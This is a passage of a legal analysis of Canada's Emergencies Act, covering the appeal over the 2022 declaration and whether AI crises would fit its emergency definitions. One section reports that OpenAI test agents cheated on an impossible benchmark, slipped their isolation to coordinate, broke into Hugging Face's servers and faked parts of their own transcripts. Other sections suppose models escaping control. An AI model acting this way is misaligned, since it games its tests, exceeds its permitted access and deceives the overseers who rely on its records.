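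The government's hindsight argument is that the courts asked whether reasonable grounds existed, when they should have asked whether cabinet was reasonable in concluding that they did. The two questions differ because a reasonable minister can misjudge the evidence. But the appeal judges stated the second question in almost the same words, so the government's complaint must be that they failed to apply it. This complaint has a little support, because the judges cited an RCMP situation report to show that existing laws were working, and officers appear to have written it a few hours after the declaration. But most of the judges' evidence was older. CSIS had given its assessment and the premiers had stated their objections before the Prime Minister decided.

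The government's argument about the burden of proof is stronger. Under *Vavilov*, the person challenging a decision must show that it is unreasonable. The appeal judges wrote that "it is for the decision-maker to establish the reasonableness of its decision", which is hard to reconcile with that rule. They may have meant only that cabinet had to explain itself, since *Vavilov* also requires fuller reasons when a decision has harsh consequences. The Supreme Court could correct the sentence and still reach the same result, because the correction would not make the Section 58 Explanation any more detailed.

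The appeal court's reading of the definition leaves out some grave situations. The government argues that a complete blockade of Canada's ports could not count as serious violence under that reading, even if it cut off food, fuel and medical supplies. Yet a member of the committee that studied the bill had discussed such a blockade as a possible threat to national security. The claim that the rulings make the Act useless depends largely on this example. But cabinet can still respond to credible threats of injury or of damage to vital infrastructure, and three other kinds of emergency do not depend on the CSIS Act's definition, so the government goes too far when it says that the bar may be "unattainable".

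The government has a simpler argument based on Rouleau's report. An experienced judge concluded that cabinet had met the test, so it seems odd to call cabinet unreasonable for concluding the same. The appeal judges replied that Rouleau's task was different from theirs. A more direct reply is that he accepted a more flexible reading of the CSIS Act's definition when cabinet applies it. If that reading is legally wrong, his agreement with ministers about the facts does not make the declaration lawful. The outcome of the appeal may therefore depend less on what happened in February 2022 than on whether the Supreme Court thinks cabinet's reading of the definition was at least reasonable.

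The two specialist commentaries discussed here largely welcome the appeal ruling. The newsletter considers it an orthodox application of *Vavilov* and describes the government's argument for a highly deferential attitude as a stretch, given how specific the Act's conditions are. It accepts that the constitutional background was a good reason to read section 3 narrowly, but warns against letting courts make reasonableness review stricter whenever they think something important is at stake, a caution that could help the government. Administrative Law Matters calls the protests "a local affair, not a national emergency", but this judgment carries less weight because its writer assisted one side. Rouleau remains the most prominent independent supporter of the view that cabinet met the test.

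Because all of the Act's conditions must be met, the government must overturn the findings on the security threat, the last-resort clause and provincial capacity, and it loses if any one of them stands. A ruling in favour of more deference could help it on all three. It would gain less by persuading the Supreme Court that the Governor in Council is separate from cabinet. That might remove the inquiry's documents from the case, but the government would then have to rely mainly on the Section 58 Explanation, in which the appeal judges found little hard evidence.

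The CCLA had urged the Supreme Court not to hear the case. It argued that the government was repeating points the appeal court had already dismissed, according to The Canadian Press' *Lower courts' reasoning 'neuters' Emergencies Act, government tells Supreme Court* (2026). After the Supreme Court agreed on 22 October 2026 to hear the appeal, the CCLA promised in its *Emergencies Act Case* (2026) to "proudly defend our historic victory", while accepting that the Act's powers are necessary in extreme circumstances.

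The docket for the Supreme Court of Canada's *Attorney General of Canada, et al. v. Canadian Civil Liberties Association* (2026) shows that the CCLA and the Canadian Constitution Foundation also won permission to cross-appeal. Their cross-appeals in the appeal court concerned the right to peaceful assembly, which the judges declined to rule on. The government must file its main written argument by 1 February 2027, and the other parties must file theirs by 30 March. The government must then answer the cross-appeals by 13 April, and any newly admitted interveners have until 10 May to file.

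As of 29 October 2026, the Supreme Court had not set a hearing date. Some written arguments are not due until May 2027, so a judgment before the second half of that year is unlikely. Until the Court rules, a cabinet that wanted to declare a public order emergency would have to meet the conditions as the Federal Court of Appeal interpreted them.

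## Would an AI crisis count as a threat to the security of Canada?

An AI crisis would probably count as a threat to the security of Canada if people were using AI to spy, commit sabotage or prepare political violence, but probably not if an AI system did the same damage without anyone intending it, however many people it harmed. The definition that the Emergencies Act borrows from the CSIS Act classifies conduct largely by its purpose, and Parliament wrote it in 1984 with people in mind. The courts that reviewed the 2022 declaration interpreted it in the context of a protest, so any answer for AI is an inference from the wording and their reasoning.

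Four hypothetical cases show how much depends on who is behind the harm:

- **The grid case.** AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, disable part of the electricity system by software. Nobody instructed them to attack it, and they cause no physical damage.
- **The violent group case.** People with a political aim use an AI model to prepare an attack meant to kill.
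- **The training run case.** Officials fear that a model a developer is about to train in Canada will escape control, but no harm has occurred.
- **The foreign model case.** A model running on computers abroad is causing serious harm in Canada.

Fitting the definition is only part of the test, because cabinet must also have reasonable grounds to believe that there is a national emergency.

### People who use AI to plan an attack

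The violent group case is the easiest of the four. Activity (c) in the definition covers conduct "directed toward or in support of" serious violence for a political, religious or ideological objective, so preparation is enough. An attack meant to kill also goes well beyond the bodily harm that both courts required. One speaker in a transcript on openparliament.ca called the definition deliberately broad, because CSIS has to investigate threats before they fully form. But the speaker was wary of broadening activity (c), which they described as being about "terrorism and violent extremism". A group planning to kill people for a political cause is a standard example of that.

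The AI model makes little difference to this result, since the group would fit the definition even if it had planned the attack from library books. The model would matter more if cabinet wanted to treat the company supplying it as part of the threat. The English words "in support of" might cover a company that didn't know what its customer was doing, but the French version, which the Federal Court of Appeal printed beside the English, makes that reading harder. It covers activities that "visent à favoriser" (aim to promote) serious violence, and a company selling a general-purpose chatbot has no such aim. The threat would come from the customers, though cabinet might still be able to give the company orders, as it did with tow-truck operators in 2022.

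A single group may also not be enough to justify a national declaration. In 2022 the Minister of Public Safety feared that a botched arrest of the "hardened cell" at Coutts could start a chain reaction of gun violence elsewhere. The Federal Court found no evidence of a similar cell anywhere else and treated the fear as speculation. In the violent group case, ministers could argue that any other group could get the same help from the same model. This argument is stronger than the one about Coutts, because officials can check what the model can do and who has access to it. But it shows only that others could plan an attack. Logs of similar requests from unconnected accounts would be much stronger evidence that some were doing so.

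### Whose objective is it when nobody gave the order?

The 2022 protesters had an obvious political objective, but in the grid case no person wanted the attack. Cabinet would have to conclude that either the AI agents or the people who deployed them had such an objective.

The wording gives some support to the idea that an agent's own purpose could count. Activity (c) refers to "activities" without specifying who must carry them out, whereas Criminal Code offences typically begin with "every person" or "every one". Investigators might even have good evidence of the purpose, because many AI agents write out their reasoning as they work. Police rarely have anything comparable for a human suspect's motive. However, a model's written reasoning may not reliably show why it acted.

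The rest of the definition points towards human actors. It exempts lawful advocacy, protest and dissent. According to openparliament.ca, a minister once summarised the definition in the House of Commons as espionage, sabotage, foreign-influenced activities, terrorism and subversion, terms that normally describe the conduct of people or states. A judge would probably be reluctant to extend the definition to software without some sign that Parliament wanted this.

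The judge might not have to decide that, because the purpose would also have to be political, religious or ideological. An agent that shut down a substation to finish a task or obtain more computing power would have no such purpose. The case is harder if an agent cut the power to make ministers abandon a plan to switch it off. If a person used a blackout to force a change in a government decision, most people would call the objective political, and it is not obvious why an agent's objective should be treated differently.

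The political objective might instead come from the people using the agents. Suppose campaigners told their agents to stop a pipeline, and the agents disabled its power supply without being told to. The campaigners would have a political objective, but the agents would have chosen the method. The English text might cover this case. The French text makes that less likely, because the campaigners were not aiming to promote violence. If a company had deployed the agents to trade electricity for profit, nobody involved would have a political objective, and activity (c) would not apply.

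### Is switching off the power violence?

Cabinet would also have to show serious violence, or the threat of it, and software that shuts down a power station may not qualify. The courts' example of serious violence against property was damage that takes down the energy supply, whereas the software would cause a blackout without damaging the station. In a memorandum to the Supreme Court, the Attorney General of Canada reads the appeal ruling as excluding every act that makes infrastructure unusable. That probably overstates the ruling, which concerned economic or speculative disruption.

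The criminal offence of mischief is a useful comparison. Section 430 of the Government of Canada's *Criminal Code* (1985) applies to anyone who wilfully destroys or damages property. Separate paragraphs cover anyone who makes property "dangerous, useless, inoperative or ineffective" and anyone who obstructs or interferes with its lawful use. Similar rules protect computer data.

This helps the government in one respect. Someone who disables a machine commits the same offence as someone who smashes it and faces the same maximum sentence, ten years if the property is worth more than $5,000. Parliament evidently did not think that disabling equipment was always less serious than breaking it. Mischief is also probably one of the property offences that the Federal Court thought could amount to serious violence. A software attack would normally alter or delete computer data, so the agents would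 have damaged something, although it is unclear whether the CSIS Act treats data as property.

But if making property inoperative were a kind of damage, Parliament would not have needed to list it separately. Mischief is also far too broad to be the test for serious violence. It includes interfering with the lawful use of property, which describes the blockade of a bridge almost exactly. If every kind of mischief were serious violence, the government should have won on this point in both courts.

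A judge who wanted to include some software attacks would therefore need a narrower test. A sensible test would be whether the act caused actual danger to life, because the Criminal Code already raises the maximum sentence for mischief to life imprisonment when it does. That test would cover a blackout that stopped ventilators or left homes without heating in January, but not a blockade that only cost businesses money.

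The appeal judges gave this approach a little support. To interpret "serious violence", they drew on the Criminal Code's definition of terrorist activity. One part of that definition covers intentionally causing a serious risk to public health or safety and does not mention violence. However, the judges were deciding how much harm violence must cause, and did not say that causing harm without force is violence. The ordinary meaning of "violence" suggests it is not. A software attack that put lives at risk for a political cause would have a reasonable chance of qualifying as a threat to the security of Canada, but a government could not be sure of that.

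The Supreme Court agreed in October 2026 to hear the government's appeal and may say something relevant in its ruling. In its memorandum, the government mentions cyber threats among the fast-moving situations the ruling could affect. But the Court can rule on the events of 2022 without deciding whether a software attack is violence.

### The Hugging Face break-in

A real incident in July 2026 raises the same questions about motive and violence. AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reconstructed the attack in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt was a contractor there.

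OpenAI had set tens of thousands of agents to work on ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must use a specified weakness to break into software and retrieve hidden data. Some of the tasks were impossible because of mistakes in the test, and the agents given those tasks began looking for ways to cheat. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages through a shared system for installing software.

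On 10 July one agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed online and posted them for the others. The next day agents uploaded malicious datasets and became able to run their own code on the company's servers. About 700 agents took part. They seem to have acted mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, and less to steal the answers. They recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was unethical and outside their assigned task.

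The incident would probably fall outside activity (c) even if the target had been Canadian. Learning how to get a better score on a test is not a political, religious or ideological objective. Some agents risked failing their own tasks so that others in the group could learn from the result. This willingness to help the group was the closest they came to a cause, but the group's goal was still to cheat on a test. Breaking into servers to look for information is a serious intrusion, but it is not serious violence as either court understood it.

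The investigation also shows that evidence of an AI agent's motive can be good but imperfect. Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning. But agents had researched ways to falsify the record of their actions, and about 7 per cent of the transcripts contained commands or results that the agents had faked. The investigators found only small examples, but they could not rule out having missed others.

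### Does sabotage need someone who meant it?

Activity (a) covers espionage and sabotage and requires neither violence nor a political objective, so it avoids both difficulties with activity (c). Nobody relied on it in 2022, and the courts did not have to interpret it. Section 2 of the CSIS Act does not define sabotage. The appeal judges looked to the Criminal Code to interpret undefined words in activity (c), presuming that the same words have the same meaning in different statutes. They would probably do the same for sabotage.

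The Criminal Code now has an offence that resembles the grid case. The Government of Canada's *Countering Foreign Interference Act* (2024) added section 52.1 on sabotage of essential infrastructure, which includes energy and information technology. The section, as it now appears in the Government of Canada's *Criminal Code*, applies to anyone who makes such infrastructure "lost, inoperable, unsafe or unfit for use". Section 52 of the Government of Canada's *Criminal Code* (2024), the older and more general sabotage offence, covers acts and omissions that impede the working of machinery. Disabling a power station with software therefore looks like sabotage if someone does it with the necessary intent.

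That proviso is the main difficulty. Section 52 requires an intent to endanger the safety, security or defence of Canada, or of allied forces there. Under section 52.1, an intent to cause a serious risk to the health or safety of the public also qualifies. The wording was different when Parliament passed the CSIS Act and the Emergencies Act. As the Department of Justice Canada's *Questions and Answers* on the 2024 reforms explains, the offence then applied to acts done for a "purpose prejudicial" to Canada's safety, a phrase dating from 1951. Both versions require a person to act with a harmful aim.

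The reforms also treat harmful software as a tool. They create a separate offence of making, possessing or distributing a device for sabotage, and the Department of Justice Canada's *Fact Sheet* gives "bots and malware" as examples of such devices. Parliament was evidently thinking about software attacks, but it still assumed that a person would be responsible for them.

The best argument against requiring human intent is that activity (a) is not a criminal offence. Criminal law normally requires a guilty mind because a conviction can take away a person's liberty. The CSIS Act's definition was written to define what an agency investigates, and a blackout needs investigating whether or not anyone planned it. The definition also includes sabotage that is merely "detrimental to the interests of Canada", which describes an effect rather than an aim.

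This argument has some force, but the damage has to be sabotage before its effect on Canada's interests matters. Without a requirement of intent, a faulty software update that crashed a power company's computers could count as sabotage, which is not how people use the word. The appeal judges also saw no reason to read the definition more loosely for cabinet than for CSIS. A court would probably require that somebody intended the harm, or at least knew it would follow.

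Knowledge may be enough for sabotage, even without intention. The Department of Justice Canada writes that courts have generally treated either as sufficient for offences of this kind, although they have said little about sabotage itself. In the grid case, the company may not know for the first few hours that its agents are disabling the electricity system. If officials tell it and it leaves the agents running, it knows what will happen. Because section 52 covers omissions, Cabinet could then argue that the accident had become sabotage.

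The sabotage route would be least useful when a company could not stop its agents, which is when the danger would be greatest. A company that tried to stop them and failed would not intend the harm, and one that succeeded would remove the need for an emergency order. Carelessness would not be enough either. The sabotage offences do not mention recklessness, which means seeing a risk and taking it anyway. Another offence in the 2024 reforms, covering secret or deceptive conduct linked to a foreign entity, does apply to people who are reckless about harming Canadian interests. A developer who released agents knowing that similar ones had attacked other systems might therefore be reckless without committing sabotage.

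Ministers might also have to decide before anyone knew who was responsible. A reasonable belief can turn out to be wrong, so credible intelligence linking a blackout to a hostile state could support a declaration even if investigators later found that the AI agents had acted without instructions. The blackout alone would not be enough, because it could equally be an accident. If investigators found this out during the thirty days, cabinet would need other grounds to continue the declaration.

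Activity (a) would be a better basis than activity (c) for a software attack that people plainly intended. It avoids the dispute about violence and poses less risk to protest. Protesters who make infrastructure inoperable commit no offence under section 52.1 if they do not intend the listed harms. For sabotage, this largely answers the appeal judges' worry that a broad definition could stifle demonstrations. The same intent requirement probably excludes the grid case.

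### Foreign influence and attacks on the government

Activity (b) fits the foreign model case most naturally. It covers harmful foreign-influenced activity that is secret, deceptive or threatening, and it doesn't require violence or a political objective. A foreign intelligence service's use of a model to impersonate Canadian officials would meet every part of this definition.

A foreign company whose model caused harm by mistake is a more doubtful case. Activity (b) does not say that the influence must come from a foreign state, although the definition uses that term elsewhere, so a company's influence might be enough. But an openly sold product is not secret, and it may count as deceptive only if its developer intended to deceive. In explaining a related offence, the Department of Justice gives a dictionary definition under which something is deceptive if it tends to make people believe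 what is false. A model that imitated a bank employee's voice would meet that definition whatever its developer intended. However, an example in the same document describes deceptive conduct as involving an intent to deceive. A court could choose either approach for the CSIS Act.

If the model posed a threat to people, cabinet would not need to show secrecy or deception, but it would still need to identify the foreign influence. If agents ended up on foreign servers without anyone directing them, their location alone might not amount to foreign influence.

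Activity (d), which concerns attempts to undermine or overthrow the constitutional system, would apply to few AI crises. People who used a model to secretly alter electoral rolls might qualify, because they would be undermining the system by covert unlawful acts. A blackout or a wave of fraud would not, unless someone was using it to undermine or overthrow the system.

### What would prove a harm that has not happened?

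The training run case fails at an earlier stage than the others. Training a model is ordinary commercial activity, and a developer who does it carelessly is not spying, committing sabotage or promoting violence. Even if officials could prove that the model would escape and kill people, that would be an accident, and none of the four activities covers accidents. Cabinet would need evidence of one of those activities, such as espionage by a foreign service planning to steal the finished model.

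Timing is a further problem. Section 17 requires cabinet to believe that a public order emergency "exists", and the French version refers to one that is occurring. The Act's part on war, by contrast, covers conflict that is real or imminent. Unpublished's *After the Freedom Convoy, What Is the Emergencies Act Actually For?* argues that the Act offers no framework for considering future threats. That slightly overstates the gap, because activity (c) covers preparations for violence, but it fairly describes how the definition treats a feared accident.

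Even if Parliament replaced the definition, as the inquiry proposed, cabinet would still need compelling and credible information. The Federal Court considered this a higher standard than the one in the Quarantine Act, which lets cabinet issue certain orders when it is "of the opinion" that the conditions are met. The Prime Minister had told the inquiry that there had been no serious violence yet but that "we could not say that there was no potential" for it. The judge called this a valid reason for concern but found that it did not satisfy the test. A warning that nobody can rule out a model's escape has the same weakness.

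Evaluations, in which researchers test what a model does under set conditions, could provide firmer evidence. But nobody can test a model before it exists, so officials would have to rely on tests of its predecessors or, once training had begun, of partly trained versions. There would be a serious basis for concern if an earlier model had repeatedly escaped from realistic test environments and the new one was similar but more capable. A single escape in an artificial test would be much weaker evidence. Officials would also have to explain why they expected an escape to cause serious harm, since a model can escape a test environment without hurting anyone.

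Incident reports are useful because they describe events that happened outside a test. The report on the Hugging Face break-in is unusually detailed, because independent investigators spent six days at OpenAI and read the agents' reasoning. But they published it on 26 August, more than six weeks after the attack ended. Their agreement with OpenAI also excluded the questions a cabinet would most want answered before stopping another training run: whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, and how training had produced the behaviour.

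A fuller investigation might answer these questions, but probably not in time. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR accepts that a full inquiry into such an incident could take weeks or months, and suggests narrower ones to establish basic facts sooner. If a training run were due to start on Monday, ministers would have to rely on a narrow investigation or one already finished.

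Expert assessments are quicker to obtain. An assessment from a technical body with experience of testing AI could deserve the same weight that the appeal judges gave CSIS, but it would have to explain why the harm was likely. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators calls the incident a major warning shot that might be the last. The investigator had studied the evidence closely but presents this as a personal view, and a general warning cannot show that a particular training run is dangerous. Cabinet would also have to answer experts who disagreed, which it failed to do with the premiers in 2022.

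The best case for acting on limited evidence is that waiting could make the harm irreversible. The government argued that cabinet should not have to wait for violence, which is more persuasive for AI than it was for the convoy. Police could still clear a street a week later, but a model that had copied itself to computers around the world might be impossible to recall. A thirty-day pause would be costly for the developer, but the developer could seek compensation. Because an unnecessary pause could be repaired and a late one might not be, it makes sense to act on a lower probability of harm.

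The best reply to the argument about irreversible harm is that Parliament has already set the standard of evidence and did not lower it for worse harms. If the size of a feared disaster could make up for weak evidence, a cabinet could justify almost any order by imagining a large enough disaster. This reply is the better interpretation of the present Act, but the argument is a good reason for Parliament to write a different law for dangerous training runs.

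If the definition did cover such a run, the government's strongest evidence would be test results from closely related models, a real incident involving one of them, and a written assessment connecting both to the planned run. This evidence would need to be complete before cabinet decided.

Under the definition as it stands, the likely results are:

| Case | (a) Espionage or sabotage | (b) Foreign-influenced activities | (c) Politically motivated serious violence | (d) Undermining or overthrowing the government |
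|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | Probably not, unless a person intended the harm or knowingly let it continue | No, unless a foreign actor influenced the agents | Probably not: no political objective, and doubtful violence | No |
| Violent group | Possibly, if the target is infrastructure | Only with foreign influence | Yes | Only if the group aims to undermine or overthrow the constitutional system |
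| Training run | No, unless there is evidence of a plan to steal or misuse the model | Only with evidence of harmful foreign involvement | No, unless someone is preparing the model for political violence | No |
| Foreign model | Yes, if people use it to spy or commit sabotage | Probably, if a foreign actor is behind it and the activity is secret, deceptive or threatening | Only if people use it for political violence | Only if people use it against the constitutional system |

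## Would another kind of emergency in the Act fit an AI crisis better?

A public welfare emergency, the kind Parliament wrote for disasters, would probably cover serious damage that an AI system causes without anyone intending it. Its definition includes accidents and doesn't require violence or a political aim, which the security definition requires and the grid case lacks. An international emergency would fit a case in which a foreign government used AI to coerce Canada. Neither kind easily covers a training run that has not yet gone wrong.

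These conclusions are less certain than those about public order emergencies, because no court has interpreted the other three definitions. The Federal Court of Appeal noted in 2026 that only a public order emergency was before it. The definitions date from 1988 and do not mention software, and the Government of Canada's version of the Act current to 21 September 2026 shows no amendment since June 2023. How they apply to AI therefore has to be inferred from their wording and from what ministers and senators said about it at the time.

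### The definition of a public welfare emergency

Under section 5 of the Act, the emergency must come from a "real or imminent" natural event such as a fire, flood or earthquake, from disease in people, animals or plants, or from "accident or pollution". It must also cause, or be capable of causing, danger to people or property, social disruption or an interruption in the supply of essential goods, services or resources.

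These effects count only if they are also serious enough to make the situation a national emergency. Suppose an AI system corrupted the records of several large banks. That would cause social disruption and perhaps a breakdown in an essential service. But the first branch of section 3 requires serious danger to the lives, health or safety of Canadians, so cabinet would need evidence, for example, that people could not buy food or medicine.

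In a House of Commons debate in November 1987, Perrin Beatty, the minister sponsoring the bill, called this a "double test", according to the Government of Canada's record, though the test was weaker then. The CCLA objected that the bill listed possible causes of an emergency without defining "emergency", which turned many provisions into "exercises in tautology". A committee then wrote the present section 3 and tightened all four specific definitions. When the bill returned to the House in April 1988, Beatty's parliamentary secretary confirmed that a situation would have to satisfy both section 3 and one of the four definitions, according to the Government of Canada's record.

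### Is a loss of control an accident?

The Act does not define "accident", so a court would start with the word's ordinary meaning. The appeal judges described this as "the natural meaning which appears when the provision is simply read through", quoting an earlier Supreme Court decision. In ordinary speech an accident is a harmful event that nobody intended, even if somebody was careless. In the grid case, neither the developer of the AI agents nor the company using them intended a blackout.

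OpenAI did not intend its agents to break into Hugging Face, but many people would hesitate to call the attack an accident, because the agents knew it was unethical and may have chosen to carry it out anyway.

The law usually looks to the intentions of people, however. If a tiger escapes from a zoo and kills a visitor, the escape is an accident from the zoo's point of view, whatever the tiger was trying to do. A judge who declined to treat an AI agent's purpose as a "political objective" under the security definition would need a good reason to treat the same purpose as proof that the blackout was not an accident. The Act does not guarantee that every disaster fits one of its categories, so a judge could still reach both conclusions, and the grid case would then fit neither kind of emergency.

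The words around "accident" support a narrower reading. Fires, floods, diseases and pollution are all physical, and most of the permitted orders address physical problems, for example by evacuating people or repairing damaged works. The French text calls this kind of emergency a "sinistre", an ordinary word for a disaster such as a fire or flood. A lawyer opposing a declaration could argue that "accident" means something like an explosion or a train crash, and that software behaving badly is too different.

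This argument is reasonable but not very strong. Parliament limited the first group of causes to "natural" phenomena but put no similar limit on accidents. It also included effects, such as a breakdown in services, that can occur without physical damage. A long blackout has physical consequences even if every transformer is intact, because homes lose heat and hospitals must rely on generators.

### What Parliament had in mind

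In debating the bill, ministers and senators had industrial disasters in mind as well as natural ones. Beatty's example in 1987 was "a massive chemical spill". Senator William Kelly, who moved second reading of the bill in the Senate, said on 28 April 1988 that public welfare emergencies could have natural or human causes, and listed "chemical spills, contagion, major accidents, and so on". His speech is in the published Senate debates (Parliament of Canada, *Emergencies Bill*, 1988).

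Another senator, John Stewart, was not satisfied. According to Parliament of Canada records, he asked on 18 May what kind of emergency would exceed a province's capacity or authority, and argued that the government should describe the situation it had in mind before Parliament delegated such powers.

Beatty gave examples at the committee hearing on 31 May, according to the Parliament of Canada's transcript. One was a derailment like the one at Mississauga, Ontario, threatening to release dangerous chemicals in Prince Edward Island, a province too small to cope. Another was an incident in New Brunswick like the one at Bhopal, India, where gas leaking from a pesticide plant killed thousands of people in 1984. These examples are the best support in the debates for treating a loss of control over AI as an accident, because in both a company loses control of a dangerous technology it is using.

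Kelly's speech also suggests how Parliament expected to distinguish accidents from attacks. He classed terrorist attacks on electricity, gas and telecommunications systems as public order emergencies, and said that a public welfare emergency involved "no threat to the security of the state". A blackout could therefore be either kind, depending on whether people had caused it deliberately, and nobody in these debates considered an attack with no human attacker.

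Other passages suggest caution. Beatty said he would be surprised if this part of the Act applied to farm animals suffering in a drought, even though the definition names drought. When Senator Lorna Marsden asked whether a government could use it to confine people with AIDS, he replied that the courts would find that such a "stretching" of the provisions went "well beyond the intent of Parliament". That answer was about detention, which raises much graver concerns than the meaning of "accident", but he plainly did not expect cabinet to be inventive with this part of the Act.

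The appeal judges relied on the parliamentary debates to interpret the definition of a public order emergency, and a court would probably do the same here. The court might be a little less strict, because one of the judges' worries in 2026 was that a broad reading would stifle protest, and calling a runaway program an accident carries little risk of that. But their other main worry, federal intrusion into provincial matters, applies just as much to disasters.

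### The grid case and the unknown cause

The grid case probably meets section 5. The blackout would be an unintended event that endangers life and interrupts an essential service, and cabinet would not have to prove physical damage or a political motive.

The type of emergency that fits could change during the crisis. If the company knowingly left its agents running, the accident could become sabotage, and cabinet would then have a stronger argument for a public order emergency.

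In the first hours, officials might not know whether they were facing runaway agents or a hostile state. Beatty told the Commons in 1987 that in extreme situations the government could invoke two or more parts of the Act at once. That might help, since cabinet could in principle have reasonable grounds to believe each of two competing explanations. But it would need some evidence for each, such as logs showing that a company's agents had sent the shutdown commands and an intelligence report linking the same agents to a foreign service.

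### An outbreak that began with AI help

Disease is the clearest case, because section 5 covers "disease in human beings" whatever its origin. If someone used an AI model to design a pathogen and released it, cabinet would not have to establish who did it or why. This matters most when the person had no political, religious or ideological aim, since activity (c) of the security definition would not apply. If the person had such an aim, the outbreak could qualify as both a public welfare emergency and a public order emergency. Kelly mentioned terrorists with "bacterial agents" when he explained public order emergencies.

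The Act also covers "imminent" disease, so cabinet might be able to act if police found a pathogen ready for release. Using the declaration against the AI model itself would be harder, because orders must be necessary for dealing with the emergency. Here the emergency would be the disease, and withdrawing the model would not treat the disease. The government would need evidence that other people were using the model to make more pathogens.

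### Can an accident be imminent before training starts?

The definition of a public welfare emergency in section 5 fits the training run case better than the security definition, which does not cover accidents. Such an emergency can also exist before the accident happens, because the cause may be "real or imminent".

The wording covers effects that "may" follow, but the accident itself must have happened or be about to happen. Officials who fear that a model will escape control usually do not know whether training will produce a model able to escape, whether it will try, or how much harm it would do.

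If water is coming through a crack in a dam, a flood is imminent even though engineers cannot say how many houses it will reach. A flood is only a possibility for regulators to consider when a company has just announced plans to build a dam of doubtful design. A model that a developer is about to train is much more like the planned dam.

The answer could change once training is under way. If monitors found a partly trained model copying itself to computers outside the developer's control, and tests had shown that it could attack power systems, Cabinet would have a serious argument that an accident was imminent. Waiting for such evidence is risky because it might come only hours before the model escapes, or afterwards, but that risk does not justify reading "imminent" as "possible".

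### When the model runs abroad

Under section 27, an international emergency must involve Canada and at least one other country. Its cause must be intimidation, coercion, or serious force or violence that someone is already using or is about to use.

Politicians in the 1980s described this as a power for very grave situations. Kelly's example was the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union came close to war. Beatty told the Commons that "only a global crisis of major proportions" could qualify, and that an incident like the 1987 Iraqi missile attack on the American warship *Stark* would not. He was defending an earlier, broader definition, so the present one should be at least as hard to meet.

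The foreign model case depends largely on whether a state is using the model. Suppose a foreign government used one to shut down Canadian hospitals and offered to stop if Canada lifted its sanctions. That would be coercion in the ordinary sense, and it would involve two countries. Cabinet could rely on the threat and the demand without showing that a software attack is violence, the requirement that makes activity (c) so doubtful.

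Other hostile acts by states fit less well. Stealing secrets with an AI model coerces nobody, so a public order emergency based on espionage would fit better. An attack without a threat or demand would also be difficult, because cabinet might have to argue that disabling computers is "serious force".

If a foreign company accidentally lost control of its model and the model damaged hospital systems in Canada, there would be no intimidation or coercion, wherever the computers were. If the company's government refused to help, the refusal would not be coercion either, unless that government used the continuing harm as leverage.

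A public welfare emergency would fit such a failure better. Section 5 does not require the accident to happen in Canada, and it would be odd if fallout from a nuclear accident abroad did not count. A court would still have to accept that a loss of control over AI is an accident, and cabinet would still face the practical problem of giving orders to a company outside the country.

Extortion of hospitals by criminals abroad using a model would be a borderline case. Section 27 does not require a state to commit the acts of coercion, but the emergency must still involve another country. A country that knowingly sheltered the criminals might count as involved, while one that merely had the servers on its territory probably would not.

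### War emergency

A war emergency, under section 37, requires a real or imminent war or other armed conflict involving Canada or one of its allies. None of the four cases, as described, involves one. This kind of emergency has no list of permitted orders, which might tempt cabinet to declare one, but Beatty stressed to senators that the government had removed insurrection from the old law's grounds and narrowed the rest. A war emergency could apply if AI attacks on Canadian networks were part of a wider armed conflict, including one that began with an attack on an ally. It is much less clear whether a cyber attack alone could be an armed conflict, and a court would be unlikely to accept that an accident was one.

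### The best fit for each case

The table assumes that the situation is also serious enough to be a national emergency and that no other law could deal with it.

| Case | Best fit | How firm |
|---|---|---|
| Grid | Public welfare | Probable, if "accident" includes harm that software causes without instructions |
| Violent group | Public order | Firm, because preparing a political killing is within the security definition |
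| Training run | Public welfare, but only once an accident is imminent | Weak before training starts |
| Foreign model used by a state to coerce Canada | International | Fairly firm, if officials can show which state is responsible |
| Foreign model that a company has lost control of | Public welfare | Tentative, for the same reason as the grid case |
| Disease outbreak caused with AI help | Public welfare, and also public order if the motive was political | Firm on the definition |

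### Why Canada did not use the Act against COVID-19

COVID-19 was a disease in human beings, and by April 2020 it was spreading across Canada. If meeting the definition in section 5 were enough, cabinet could have declared a public welfare emergency, but it never did. This is the closest evidence of how governments treat this part of the Act.

That month, Prime Minister Justin Trudeau wrote to the premiers to ask for their views on a declaration. He asked whether the situation exceeded "the capacity or authority of a province or territory" or of existing laws (CTV News, *Neither necessary nor advisable*). His question closely follows section 3. Trudeau's office called the letter a procedural step (The Canadian Press, 2020), and the government had to consult the provinces before it could make a declaration (CHEK News).

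The premiers conferred and quickly agreed to oppose the idea. Scott Moe of Saskatchewan, who chaired their joint council, replied that the provinces and territories had "not identified any current issues that require this measure". A senior federal source told CTV News that there was little debate when the premiers then spoke to Trudeau. They had not been quite unanimous at first. Global News reported that Blaine Higgs of New Brunswick favoured using the Act to "unify our approach as a nation", while Doug Ford of Ontario wanted provinces to remain free to act alone.

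Federal officials also saw the Act as a last resort. Public Safety Canada's briefing note *Emergency Management Act and Emergencies Act* (20 April 2020) lists three conditions for using it: a serious danger to Canadians, provinces unable to deal with the danger, and no other law adequate to deal with it. None concerns the cause of the emergency, presumably because nobody doubted that COVID-19 was a disease.

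The premiers' opposition did not bind cabinet. Section 14 requires consultation with every affected province, but consent only when the emergency's direct effects are confined to one province or occur principally there. Beatty had told senators that otherwise there was "nothing resembling a provincial veto". When Kelly asked in 1988 what would happen if nine of the ten provinces objected, officials assured him that the government would have to do little more than notify them. The objections still mattered a great deal in practice, because cabinet would have needed reasonable grounds to believe that the provinces could not cope, and the provinces had just written to say that they could.

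The 2020 episode shows that a crisis can match section 5 perfectly and still not meet the hardest conditions. But one decision by one government is limited evidence, and the same Prime Minister declared a public order emergency two years later over the objections of most provinces. The consultation rule is a further drawback in the grid case. If the blackout were mainly in one province, that province would have to say that it could not cope. If it affected several, cabinet would have to consult all of them before declaring an emergency, because section 14 has no exception like the one that lets cabinet consult some provinces after declaring a public order emergency.

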